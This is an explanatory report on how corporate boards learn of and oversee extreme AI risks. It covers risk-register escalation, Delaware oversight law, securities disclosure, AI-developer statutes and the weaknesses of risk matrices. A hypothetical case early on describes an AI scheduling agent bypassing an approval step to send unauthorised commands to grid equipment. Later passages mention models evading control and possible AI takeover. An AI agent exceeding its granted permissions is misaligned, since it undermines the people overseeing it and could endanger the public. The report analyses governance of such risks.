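# How corporate boards oversee low-probability transformative AI risks

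## How risks reach a board, and what a transformative AI risk is

Board oversight of transformative AI risk covers how corporate directors learn of the most extreme dangers from artificial intelligence and whether they act on them. Transformative AI means AI that would change the economy or society on the scale of the industrial revolution, for good or ill. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario of how AI might develop over a few years, predicted an impact "exceeding that of the Industrial Revolution" within a decade. Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI contributes to mass death, vast damage or a lasting loss of human control.

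AI developers train the most capable general models, and their own products could cause a disaster. Almost every other company only uses AI. Its directors could neither cause nor prevent most of the disasters that worry forecasters, but they decide how much of the business an AI system may run. The two kinds of board therefore face different questions, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the other.

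### What a board is and what it sees

Shareholders elect a board of directors to supervise the managers who run the company. The board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, approves the largest decisions and oversees risk. In Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, directors have a duty to try in good faith to maintain a reporting system and to heed its warnings.

Spencer Stuart (2025), a recruitment firm that reviews S&P 500 proxy statements every year, found that the boards of these large US companies had an average of 10.7 directors. About 86% of directors were independent, which under stock exchange rules means roughly that they have no job at the company and no other close tie to it. Boards met an average of 7.1 times in the year, down from 7.9 in 2020, and about a third met five times or fewer. Technology companies tend to have smaller boards than financial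 companies, roughly eight members compared with about ten, according to *Board Practices and Composition in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500* (2025), on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance.

Much of the detailed work happens in committees of four or five directors. The New York Stock Exchange requires an audit committee, a compensation committee, and a nominating and governance committee. The audit committee oversees the accounts, the outside auditor and internal controls, and at many companies it also takes any risk not assigned elsewhere. It met 8.1 times on average. A risk committee looks across all the company's risks, but only 11% of S&P 500 boards have one, mostly in finance, where regulators require it. In information technology, the figure is 1%. The share of boards with a science and technology committee, which reviews research and technical strategy, rose from 12% in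 2020 to 18% in 2025. Healthcare companies are the most likely to have one. AI therefore has no standard place on a board, and how it is overseen depends a good deal on where each company assigns it.

Directors also have little time. *2025 Inside the Public Company Boardroom* (Sikora, 2025) cited a National Association of Corporate Directors survey in which independent directors' hours rose from under 250 to over 300 a year in a decade. Spencer Stuart (2024) reported a lower figure of 242 hours. That gives a director six to eight working weeks a year for all board work, including accounts, acquisitions, executive pay, chief executive succession and risk. Boards gain new members slowly. S&P 500 boards added an average of 0.7 independent directors in 2026, according to Spencer Stuart's *New Director Snapshot* (2026).

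Boards meet periodically and rely heavily on information from the managers they supervise, which Jørgensen (2026) calls a basic constraint of the job in *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance*. Among 69 respondents to Deloitte's *Board use of AI*, 77% said their boards had built up knowledge of AI through management briefings in the previous six months, and 26% through presentations by outside experts. Boards get less information between meetings, and Corporate Board Member found that 53% of directors do not often receive real-time data. Directors can ask for more information, but it is hard for them to ask about a risk that nobody has mentioned.

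### One risk, from an engineer to the full board

In a hypothetical case, an electricity company uses an AI agent from an outside supplier to schedule repairs. During a test, an engineer sees the agent bypass an approval step and send a command to the equipment that controls the grid. The engineer reports that the agent had no permission to do this, and that dozens of other utilities use the same agent, so the same fault could black out a whole region.

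The next step varies between companies. Quinn, Ivy and colleagues (2025) describe a typical route in *Staging Cybersecurity Risks for Enterprise Risk Management and Governance Oversight*, which they wrote for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency. It covers cybersecurity risk, which is probably the established type of risk most similar to AI risk. Their scheme links risk registers, which are internal lists that give each risk a rating, an owner and a planned response. Registers for single systems feed into a register for each division, and those feed into one for the whole company.

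The engineer's manager first decides whether the report belongs on a risk register. Quinn and colleagues advise removing entries that are really vulnerabilities or audit findings, after talking with whoever keeps the register. This is sensible, but it is also the first point where a risk can drop out before reaching the board. An agent that skips an approval step looks like a bug, so somebody repairs the step and closes the ticket, and the risk of a regional blackout is never entered on the register.

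If the risk becomes an entry, it needs a risk owner, a named person with the authority to manage it. Here that might be the head of grid operations, who can restrict the agent's access but has no power over the supplier's model or other utilities. The owner has an incentive to describe the part he or she can fix, so the entry now reads "third-party software has excessive access rights". The owner may also decide to accept the risk and do nothing more.

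A risk manager then combines the division's registers. Rare risks can disappear at this stage. Quinn and colleagues expect that some will "occur so infrequently" that they do not merit a place on the next register up. The manager also merges similar risks. In their example, separate entries about the theft of business documents, patient records and employees' financial data become one entry about an outsider who steals sensitive documents. They warn that the merged entry must still specify the type of information, because likelihood and harm differ by type. The electricity company's entry would probably be merged with others about access rights and lose the detail that the agent acted without permission, which was the reason to think of it as an AI risk.

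The executive risk committee, usually some combination of the chief risk officer, the finance chief and the operating chief, then picks a shorter list of top risks, called the risk profile, from the company-wide register. Its members may change the ratings on their own judgement, and they rank risks by their effect on the company's objectives. Quinn and colleagues define risk as "the effect of uncertainty on objectives" and conclude that a risk which affects no objective is unlikely to be a priority. A utility's committee therefore considers a regional blackout only to the extent that the company would lose money, customers or its licence, and leaves out deaths among other utilities' customers unless avoiding them is one of the company's objectives.

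A board committee, usually the audit committee, receives the risk profile in a pack with a lot of other material. The committee's chair then gives the full board a summary, which is often short. By that point five or six people have edited the engineer's two points, and the board may well not hear either of them.

The scheme has safeguards. Emergencies go through a separate incident process. Any manager should be able to check the raw registers behind a summary, and a changed rating is meant to prompt a conversation with the people who set the old one. Quinn and colleagues also point out that recent natural disasters did far more damage than anyone had first expected. Still, even when everyone acts in good faith, the route filters risks by how often they occur and what they would cost the company. An extreme AI risk ranks low on both measures, because it has never occurred and most of its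 victims would be outside the company.

### Four kinds of AI risk

"AI risk" in a board paper can refer to losses that have very little in common.

| Kind of risk | At a company that uses AI | At an AI developer | Would the company survive to report it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational failure | A scheduling agent shuts down a substation | An outage cuts off customers for a day | Nearly always |
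| Legal and reputational harm | A hiring tool rejects applicants unlawfully | Injured users or copyright holders sue | Usually |
| Rapid obsolescence | AI does the work that clients paid the firm's staff to do | A rival's model makes its own unsaleable | Sometimes, and a failing company may go on filing reports for a while |
| Catastrophe for society | A supplier's model contributes to mass death or escapes human control | Its own model does so | Perhaps not, and investors and courts might not survive either |

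The boundaries between risk categories are conventions. The Basel Committee, which sets standards for bank supervision, defines operational risk as the risk of loss from failed processes, people and systems or from external events. This definition, which Quinn and colleagues quote, includes legal risk but excludes strategic and reputational risk. A bank following it would classify a lawsuit over a chatbot as an operational risk, but would put the collapse of its business model in another category.

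Whether a company would survive an event determines what evidence of it can exist. Outages and lawsuits leave records, so managers can count them and insurers can price them. Obsolescence leaves some records too. A board can learn almost nothing about the risk of the worst catastrophes from a clean record, because no company would survive one to report it. A developer might survive a lesser catastrophe, such as an AI-assisted attack that killed thousands, though the claims against it could exceed everything it owns.

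Transformative AI could bring both obsolescence and catastrophe, and these risks push a board toward opposite decisions. Companies usually respond to the fear of obsolescence by adopting AI faster or, if they develop it, by releasing models sooner. A board that hears only about obsolescence may conclude that caution is the main danger.

### Why "low-probability" is in dispute

Risk managers call an outcome a tail risk when they judge it unlikely but far more harmful than ordinary risks. People who follow AI closely disagree enormously about how likely an AI catastrophe is.

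On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts sharply earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In August Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecasts were the earliest in the group, had given only a 50% chance that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029.

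Their main evidence came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which spent eleven weeks examining the AI developer Anthropic. As the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on a combined index of test scores, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that by October 2026 about 80% of the extra speed came from AI itself, and stressed how uncertain the guess was. It concluded that growth in computing power could not explain the change, but the public version of its report omits the evidence for that, so an outside director could not check this step.

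Lifland and colleagues derived an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times from METR's figures. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%. This could mean that AI is moving faster than almost anyone thought, or that the model was never very good, and the group's record gives some support to both explanations. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress had run at about 65% of the pace they had forecast, a figure they later raised to 75%. Between those two estimates, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a developer's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. A board that had entered any of these dates in its risk register would have had to change it within months.

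A forecast of when AI will reach a capability does not by itself show how likely a disaster is. Lifland and colleagues link the two by claiming that developers are not on track to align a system with that capability, meaning to make it reliably pursue the goals they intend. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months and wants development to pause.

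At a conference in September 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was asked for his "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity. He put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, as Axios reported in *Amodei on AI* (2025). In an interview with Fortune (2023), he had put the chance that it goes wrong at "maybe 10% or 20%". These are spoken answers with no published method behind them, "really badly" may cover much more than extinction, and the rise from 20% to 25% could easily be noise. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described a memo in which Amodei expects a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" within a year or two and remains optimistic, provided that AI companies and governments take the threats more seriously.

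Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, is a prominent critic of Amodei, but their dispute in Fortune (2025) is mostly about Amodei's motives. According to the article, Huang and others think Amodei believes nobody else can build AI safely and so wants to control the industry. Amodei called this an "outrageous lie" and objected to being called a "doomer". Both men sell products that depend on AI, and their exchange gives no reason to change the risk estimate.

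The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a fuller argument for doubt in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, much as electricity did, because organisations adopt inventions far more slowly than laboratories produce them. METR's later estimate does not refute this, because it concerns the pace inside one laboratory. Their argument gives a retailer or an insurer fair reason to expect a slower upheaval than the forecasters do. It is less reassuring about a disaster that begins inside a laboratory, because slow adoption elsewhere would not help.

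No director can settle how likely the outcome is, and most will not try. "Low-probability" describes how a company's risk process would ordinarily class it, not an established fact about AI. Someone who accepts Amodei's 25% cannot reasonably call the probability low. Someone who thinks it is closer to one in a thousand would still have to explain why that is small enough to leave the risk off the list.

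### What it takes to register a risk

The question is whether boards notice these risks and act on them. Counting mentions of AI will not answer it, since a company can discuss AI on every page of its annual report without any director having thought about a catastrophe. A board registers a risk only if the risk passes five tests:

1. The company has recorded it, in words that still describe the extreme outcome. "Excessive access rights" would fail.
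2. Someone has rated it, for likelihood and for harm, even if only as a range.
3. A named person owns it and has the authority to do something about it.
4. Managers have escalated it, so that a board committee or the full board has seen it in recognisable form.
5. It can change a decision: there is some choice that the board would make differently because of it.

The fifth is the hardest to pass and the hardest to observe from outside, because a company seldom publishes what its board would have done otherwise. Passing also means different things for different companies. The electricity company's board would pass if it refused to connect the agent to the grid controls until the supplier had explained the fault. An AI developer's board would pass if it were able and willing to delay or stop a model.

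## What the law makes directors oversee and disclose

Delaware law requires much less of directors than the five tests above. A court will rarely ask whether directors rated a risk correctly or acted on it wisely. Federal securities law requires listed companies to tell investors about material risks. California and the EU go further and require AI developers to assess catastrophic risks, as New York will from January 2027.

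### The duty of oversight

For most of the twentieth century Delaware directors had little duty to look for trouble. In 1963, as the Delaware courts recalled in *In re Citigroup* (2009), the state's Supreme Court ruled that directors with no cause for suspicion need not run a "corporate system of espionage". The Court of Chancery, which hears Delaware's company disputes, revised this in *Caremark* (1996), a case about a healthcare company whose staff had allegedly broken a federal law against paying for referrals. Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors could be liable for a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight. The Supreme Court adopted this standard in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), which gives directors two ways to breach the duty:

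1. They completely fail to set up any system of reporting or controls.
2. They set one up but consciously fail to monitor it, and so never learn of problems that need their attention.

Either way, the shareholders who sue must show bad faith, which here means that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Carelessness is not enough, and most company charters free directors from paying damages even for gross negligence, though Delaware does not allow a charter to excuse bad faith. The suits are "derivative", meaning that shareholders sue on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company. Before a suit can proceed, the shareholders usually have to show with specific facts that the board could not fairly decide for itself whether the company should sue. Allen thought an oversight claim was "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win. In *Stone*, a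 bank had paid $50 million in fines over its employees' failures to comply with the Bank Secrecy Act, but the board had set up a compliance programme and the directors won.

In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, Leo Strine, then Delaware's chief justice, described a board with no such programme (Strine, 2019). The company, Blue Bell, made almost nothing but ice cream. In 2015 three people died from listeria, a bacterium that had spread through its plants. Managers had received five positive tests in 2013 and ten in 2014. The board minutes contain no discussion of listeria until after the first recall, and in September 2014 the directors heard only that an outside sanitation audit "went well".

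The directors replied that Blue Bell had safety manuals, government inspections and outside audits, and that managers regularly briefed them on operations. Strine answered that these showed what managers did, but that none was a system for telling the board about food safety. Blue Bell had no food safety committee, no regular slot for the subject on the board's agenda and no rule about which reports the board must receive. Food safety was "essential and mission critical" for the company, so the lack of any board-level system supported an inference of bad faith. That was enough for the suit to continue, though the court did not decide whether the directors were liable.

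Lawyers call the risks that a board cannot leave to managers "mission critical." *Nvidia board's idolatry of Jensen Huang could open the door* (Tian, 2026) reports that Boeing's directors settled a claim over aircraft safety for $237.5 million. Tian concludes that boards must themselves monitor any risk that could destroy the company, even an unforeseeable one. This is good advice, but it goes well beyond what Delaware courts have required.

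*Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Matera, 2026) explains that the Court of Chancery extended the duty of oversight to officers, within their own areas, in a 2023 case about McDonald's. An AI developer's head of safety could therefore face a claim for knowingly keeping a serious warning from the board. In July 2025 an $8 billion claim against Meta's directors and officers went to trial, perhaps the first such trial of a public company director in Delaware, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *duty of oversight* page. The parties settled on the second day, so there was no ruling. But in March 2025 Delaware amended its law to limit the records that shareholders can demand before they sue, mostly to minutes and other formal board papers, which makes a board's minutes even more important than they were for Blue Bell.

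### The limit: business risk

In *Citigroup*, which arose from the financial crisis, shareholders argued that the bank's directors had ignored obvious signs of trouble in subprime mortgages, including rising foreclosures and the failure of several large lenders. The bank's committee for overseeing risk met eleven times in 2006 and twelve times in 2007. The court dismissed the oversight claims. It distinguished failing to watch for fraud or crime inside the company from failing to see how large a business risk was, and held that business losses, "even catastrophic losses", are not in themselves evidence of misconduct.

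The court thought that after a very unlikely and very large loss, judges who already know the outcome could almost never tell whether the directors had misjudged the risk or had judged it correctly and been unlucky. Without a rule against second-guessing, directors would avoid the risks that earn investors their returns.

Richards, Layton & Finger's *In re Citigroup* (2009) argued that the court's Citigroup decision recognised a duty to oversee business risk in principle but made it nearly impossible to enforce. The law firm often defends directors, including some of those in the Blue Bell case, but later decisions have largely supported its reading.

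The SolarWinds case tested the limit on a risk the court considered critical. Russian hackers hid malicious code in updates to the company's software, affecting up to 18,000 customers, and the shares lost almost 40% of their value. In the 26 months between SolarWinds' stock market listing and the discovery of the attack, the full board never discussed cybersecurity, although a committee heard one briefing on it. An outsider had told the company's technical staff that "solarwinds123" was in use as a password.

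In *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022), the Delaware Court of Chancery still dismissed the suit. SolarWinds had a minimal reporting system, and the worst warnings had never reached the directors. The company had also broken no "positive law", meaning binding law rather than guidance. The SEC had published guidance on disclosing cyber risks, and the New York Stock Exchange a guide for directors, but neither required any particular security measures. The judge could imagine an "extreme hypothetical" in which directors would be liable over business risk alone, but no Delaware court had ever held directors liable on that basis. The Delaware Supreme Court (2023) affirmed for the same reasons.

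This result is somewhat perverse because directors are safer from liability if staff keep a warning from them, provided that some reporting system existed. *Marchand* limits the problem only where a board has set up no reporting system.

### Would an AI catastrophe fall inside the duty?

No Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI as of May 2026, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). Directors' duties to oversee AI therefore have to be inferred from older cases.

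For a company that only uses AI, most extreme scenarios fall outside the board's duty of oversight. A consulting firm whose clients replace it with software has suffered a business loss, as Citigroup did. If criminals use AI to rob a bank, the bank is a victim, as SolarWinds was. If a model from a retailer's supplier escapes human control and causes mass death, the retailer's shareholders would struggle to connect the disaster to anything their board did.

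The electricity company in the earlier example is in a weaker position. US grid operators must follow binding reliability standards, some of which cover electronic access to control systems. If the AI agent's access broke those standards and the board had no system for receiving reports on grid security, the case would look much like Blue Bell's. The claim would still concern the breach of access rules, not whether the directors had considered a regional blackout.

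An AI developer's own models could cause a catastrophe, and their safety is about as central to its business as food safety was to Blue Bell's. Until recently, however, no US law required a developer to assess catastrophic risk, so its directors could have argued that releasing a dangerous model was a business judgement. Harvard University's *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management* argues that directors' duty of oversight could apply even without a breach of law, if a company depends heavily on AI, the risk is ubiquitous and non-binding standards point to a duty to act. It cites the SolarWinds decision, but this is a generous reading, because the directors won that case even though all three conditions were arguably present.

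California's SB 53 gives shareholders a firmer basis for an oversight claim. Since January 2026, it has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If a board had no way to learn whether the company was following its framework, it would be ignoring a binding law on a mission-critical risk, which is close to the facts of *Marchand*. Directors also act in bad faith if they intend the company to break the law, so a board cannot choose to violate the statute and accept the fine, however small.

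The duty is still a weak safeguard. A board that received regular safety reports, discussed them and released the model anyway would very probably win if shareholders sued, because the law protects honest decisions that turn out badly. Akin Gump's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* advises boards to take a company-wide view of AI risk and warns that scattered oversight at lower levels is not enough. It also notes that detailed regulation gives directors a baseline to meet in other areas, whereas AI regulation is fragmented.

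A derivative suit also requires the company to survive, and any damages go to the company rather than to victims outside it. Shareholders have so far sued over more ordinary matters. Law360's *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement* reports a claim that Apple's directors and executives knowingly used copyrighted material, and Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* describes one about copyright and voiceprints. Both complaints were filed in California federal court in 2026 and allege breaches of existing law, as one would expect from the Delaware cases.

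### What companies must tell investors

Item 105 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's main list of what companies must disclose, requires a company to discuss the material factors that make an investment in it "speculative or risky". The company must explain how each risk affects it, and the rule discourages listing risks that could apply to any company. An ordinary company therefore has a defensible reason to leave out the risk of an AI catastrophe that would hurt all businesses alike, but an AI developer does not, because its own product might cause the catastrophe.

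Item 407(h) requires companies to describe, usually in the proxy statement, the board's role in overseeing risk. It leaves the form of oversight to the company and does not require a list of the risks that directors discussed. A company can comply by writing that its audit committee oversees risk and receives regular reports from management.

The SEC had no disclosure rule specific to AI as of mid-2026 and seemed unlikely to adopt one, according to *The Impact of AI on Corporate Risk Reporting* (2026) in The Pomerantz Monitor, a newsletter from a law firm that represents investors. In December 2025, the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee recommended that companies define what they mean by AI and disclose how their boards oversee it, if at all.

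The SEC has been moving towards less disclosure. In *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), SEC chair Paul Atkins invited comments by April on how to limit the regulation to material information. In February, he and a senior official complained that risk factors had become too long and defensive, according to Jones Day's *SEC Outlines 2026 Disclosure Reform Priorities* (2026). One idea was a standard set of baseline risks. If AI catastrophe were included, investors would learn nothing about how exposed a particular company was. The officials also criticised rules that push companies to adopt governance practices by requiring them to disclose whether they have done so, and Item 407(h) could be open to that objection. However, the proposal the SEC (2026) published in November concerns executive and director pay.

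SEC enforcement has mostly targeted companies that oversold their AI. Bloomberg Government's *SEC's 700% Increase in AI Disclosures Sets Stage for Litigation* (2026) counted 23 AI-related SEC actions in federal court since 2000. Only three involved public companies, all small, and most of the rest concerned promotional schemes or stock offerings that never happened.

Private suits give companies a stronger reason to warn. A 1995 federal law created a "safe harbour" that protects a company's forecasts if they come with meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Pomerantz, a firm that sues companies, argues that boilerplate about AI may not qualify, and that a warning repeated unchanged every year may suggest the danger it describes has already materialised. The firm has an interest in that view, but courts do require specific warnings.

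The safe harbour does not cover initial public offerings, so a developer going public has to rely on an older court doctrine, under which specific warnings can still protect an optimistic forecast from liability. Investors who buy in the offering can also sue if the prospectus omits a required material fact, even if the omission was an honest mistake. Omissions from annual reports carry less risk. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that investors cannot use the SEC's main anti-fraud rule to sue over an omission unless it made some other statement misleading. A company's lawyers will therefore tend to put more about catastrophe into a prospectus than into an annual report, even if the board's views are the same.

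### Why a bigger catastrophe does not count for more

These disclosure duties depend on materiality. The leading case on uncertain events is *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), about a company that had falsely denied being in merger talks. The US Supreme Court held that a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. For an event that may never happen, this means weighing its probability against the size of its effect on the company.

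Suppose that a developer is worth $50 billion and has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that wipes out its whole value. The expected loss to shareholders is

0.01 × $50 billion = $500 million.

Now suppose the disaster would also do $10 trillion of damage to everyone else. The expected harm to outsiders is $100 billion, 200 times the expected loss to shareholders, which stays at $500 million because they cannot lose more than their shares are worth. This measure therefore counts a disaster that kills a billion people the same as an accounting fraud that bankrupts the company.

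Because of the cap, a board that considered only its shareholders' expected returns would reject a six-month delay that removed the risk but reduced the company's value by $1 billion. If the probability were one in a thousand, the expected loss would fall to $50 million, or 0.1% of the company's value, and the company's lawyers could reasonably argue for omitting the risk from the annual report.

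*Basic* measures magnitude against the company's own activity, which gives a court little reason to count losses elsewhere in an investor's portfolio. Those losses can still matter to shareholders, most of whom own other shares too. A pension fund invested across the whole market would lose far more than its stake in the developer, so its managers might reasonably want to know about the $10 trillion.

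Delaware law does not require boards to use this arithmetic. The rule that protects directors who take risks also protects those who turn down profit for the sake of safety, if they can honestly connect the decision to the company's long-term interests. Directors of Anthropic and OpenAI have more freedom because both companies are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. OpenAI has also accepted conditions from the attorneys general of California and Delaware. At most companies, the law lets directors consider harm to outsiders but does not require them to assign it any value.

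### Laws aimed at AI developers

SB 53 focuses on harm to outsiders. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. The statute does not count a fall in share prices as damage, which is almost the reverse of the calculation under *Basic*.

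| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Developers with revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Largely the same developers | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 |
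| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Enforced by | State attorney general | State attorney general, with a new office in the financial regulator | European Commission |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

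Under SB 53, a large developer's framework must describe how the company assesses catastrophic risks, including risks from models it uses only internally, and how its internal governance ensures that staff follow the framework. The company must review the framework every year and can be fined for failing to follow it. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about these risks, though the law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

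A less noticed provision of SB 53 requires large developers to give staff who work on these risks an anonymous way to report a serious danger. At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any accused of wrongdoing. In the earlier example, managers could reduce an engineer's warning to a line about access rights before the board saw it. The provision gives engineers who work on catastrophic risk at these developers another way to reach the board. A report may still be brief or badly written, and directors may ignore it, but they would find it harder to claim that they hadn't been told.

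The law also sets no limit on acceptable risk, and each developer writes the framework it must follow. A $1 million fine is trivial for a company with billions in revenue, so directors' duty not to knowingly break the law may do more than the fine to make the board pay attention.

The EU has stronger powers. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply. It specifies four risks to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It also expects signatories to assign oversight of these risks to a board committee or another suitable independent body, and to give that body adequate resources. Neither Item 407(h) nor Delaware law goes that far.

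Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, and restrict their sale or order their withdrawal. The maximum fine would be $1.5 billion for a developer with $50 billion in yearly turnover. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 fully into compliance.

### The UK's approach to emerging risks

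The catastrophic-risk duties described above fall on developers, although the EU's AI Act also places other duties on companies that only use AI. The UK Corporate Governance Code, which applies to most large companies on the London Stock Exchange's main market, comes closer to a duty on ordinary boards to look for unfamiliar dangers. Under the Code, directors should make a "robust assessment" of principal and emerging risks. Principal risks include those that could threaten the company's business model, solvency or reputation, and directors should consider their likelihood and effect. For emerging risks, the company must explain in its annual report how it identifies them. A board can therefore list transformative AI as an emerging risk before anyone has agreed on a probability, which is harder under a test of materiality.

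For financial years beginning in or after January 2026, the board should also declare whether the company's material controls worked effectively at the end of the year and describe any that did not. Each board decides which controls are material. A utility might include limits on what an AI agent can do to its grid equipment, while a retailer might include no AI controls.

A company may depart from the Code if it explains why, and no regulator fines it for a poor assessment. The first declarations covering a calendar year are due in reports published in 2027, so it is too early to say how many boards will treat controls over AI as material.

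## Risk registers and how their scoring treats rare, extreme events

The UK Code leaves each board to decide how to find and rank its risks. Most large companies, in the UK and elsewhere, keep a risk register and rank the entries with a simple score. That score often determines which risks the board hears about, but it is a poor way to rank rare disasters.

### What an entry contains

Registers vary between companies, but most have roughly the fields below. The entry is for the electricity company described earlier and assumes, generously, that the engineer's warning reached the register intact.

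| Field | What it records | The electricity company's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Why it could happen | The supplier's AI agent can skip an approval step |
| Event | What would happen | The agent sends unauthorised commands to grid equipment |
| Consequence | What would follow | A blackout across the region, and perhaps at other utilities |
| Likelihood | 1 to 5, before controls | 2 |
| Impact | 1 to 5, before controls | 5 |
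| Controls | What already limits the risk | An operator approves each command |
| Residual score | Likelihood × impact, if the controls work | 1 × 5 = 5 |
| Owner | Who must manage it | Head of grid operations |
| Response | What the company will do | Disconnect the agent until the supplier explains the fault |

Before controls, the risk scores 2 × 5 = 10. The company halves this to a residual score of 5 because it counts the operator's approval as a control, even though the engineer's complaint was that the agent had bypassed an approval step. Boards mostly see residual scores, so an untested control can lower a risk's ranking as much as one that works.

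### The five-by-five matrix

Multiplying likelihood by impact gives a score from 1 to 25. Managers plot the scores on a five-by-five grid, usually coloured green, amber and red, which they call a risk matrix or heat map. Each company chooses its own bands. A large one might use these:

| Score | Likelihood in a year | Loss to the company |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 1% | Under $1 million |
| 2 | 1–10% | $1–10 million |
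| 3 | 10–50% | $10–100 million |
| 4 | 50–90% | $100 million–$1 billion |
| 5 | Over 90% | Over $1 billion |

The board also sets a risk appetite, meaning how much risk of each type it will accept in pursuit of the company's goals. Managers turn this into a cut-off, and entries above it go to the board.

Companies rarely publish their cut-offs, but public bodies often do. Hospital trusts in England's National Health Service publish many of their registers in board papers. A 2008 guide from the now-closed National Patient Safety Agency labelled scores of 4 to 6 "moderate", 8 to 12 "high" and 15 to 25 "extreme", and many trusts send their boards only the risks that score 15 or more. A risk with a likelihood of 1 or 2 can never reach such a board, because its maximum score is 10 (2 × 5). The guide's top impact rating starts at a single death, so an error that kills one patient and an event that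 kills thousands both score 5 for impact.

### How the matrix reverses the order

Suppose a very large company has two entries on its register. One is a catastrophe with a 0.5% chance each year of costing the company $50 billion. The other is a moderate failure, such as a faulty software update, with a 60% chance of costing it $20 million. On the bands above, the catastrophe scores 1 × 5 = 5 and the failure scores 4 × 3 = 12. If the cut-off for reporting to the board is 10, the board hears only about the failure.

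The expected yearly losses are in the opposite order:

0.005 × $50 billion = $250 million

0.60 × $20 million = $12 million

Measured by expected loss, the catastrophe is about 21 times worse. It would remain the worse risk at any probability above 0.024% a year, or about one in 4,200, so the conclusion doesn't depend much on the 0.5% estimate. Expected loss also understates the difference, because the company could lose $20 million every year and keep operating, while a $50 billion loss might put it out of business. It also leaves out harm to people outside the company, for the same reason the earlier materiality calculation did.

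Part of the problem is that the top impact band has no upper limit, so losses of $2 billion and $50 billion both score 5. The scores are also ranks, and multiplying them as if they were amounts distorts the results. Here, going from 1 to 4 on likelihood represents a 120-fold increase, while going from 3 to 5 on impact, a smaller step in score, represents a 2,500-fold increase.

A company could fix the arithmetic fairly easily by making each band on both scales ten times the one below, with enough bands to reach $50 billion. The catastrophe would then sit two bands below the failure on likelihood and three bands above it on impact. Adding the scores, which is correct with tenfold steps, would rank the catastrophe first, but someone would still have to estimate the 0.5% likelihood.

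### Cox's critique and the replies

Companies adopted risk matrices without much evidence that they work. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found them used in fields from terrorism to highway construction and encouraged by national and international standards, but found little rigorous research on whether they improved decisions. He showed mathematically that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. It can give the same rating to risks of very different size and can rate the smaller of two risks higher. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) retells one of his examples of the last error, about fuel leaks rated under a US military safety standard.

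Risk matrices do worst when frequent hazards are mild and severe ones are rare, which is the usual pattern. In one of Cox's examples, frequency and severity each run from 0 to 1, the matrix splits both scales at 0.5, and the two values for any hazard add up to 0.75. A hazard at 0.375 on both scales has an expected harm of 0.14 and gets the lowest rating. One with a frequency of 0.1 and a severity of 0.65 has an expected harm of 0.065 but gets a medium rating. Every hazard rated medium in this example has a lower expected harm than every hazard with the lowest rating, so a manager would do better choosing at random. The matrix overrates the rare, severe hazard here, but matrices understate extreme risks when the top band is open-ended, as most are.

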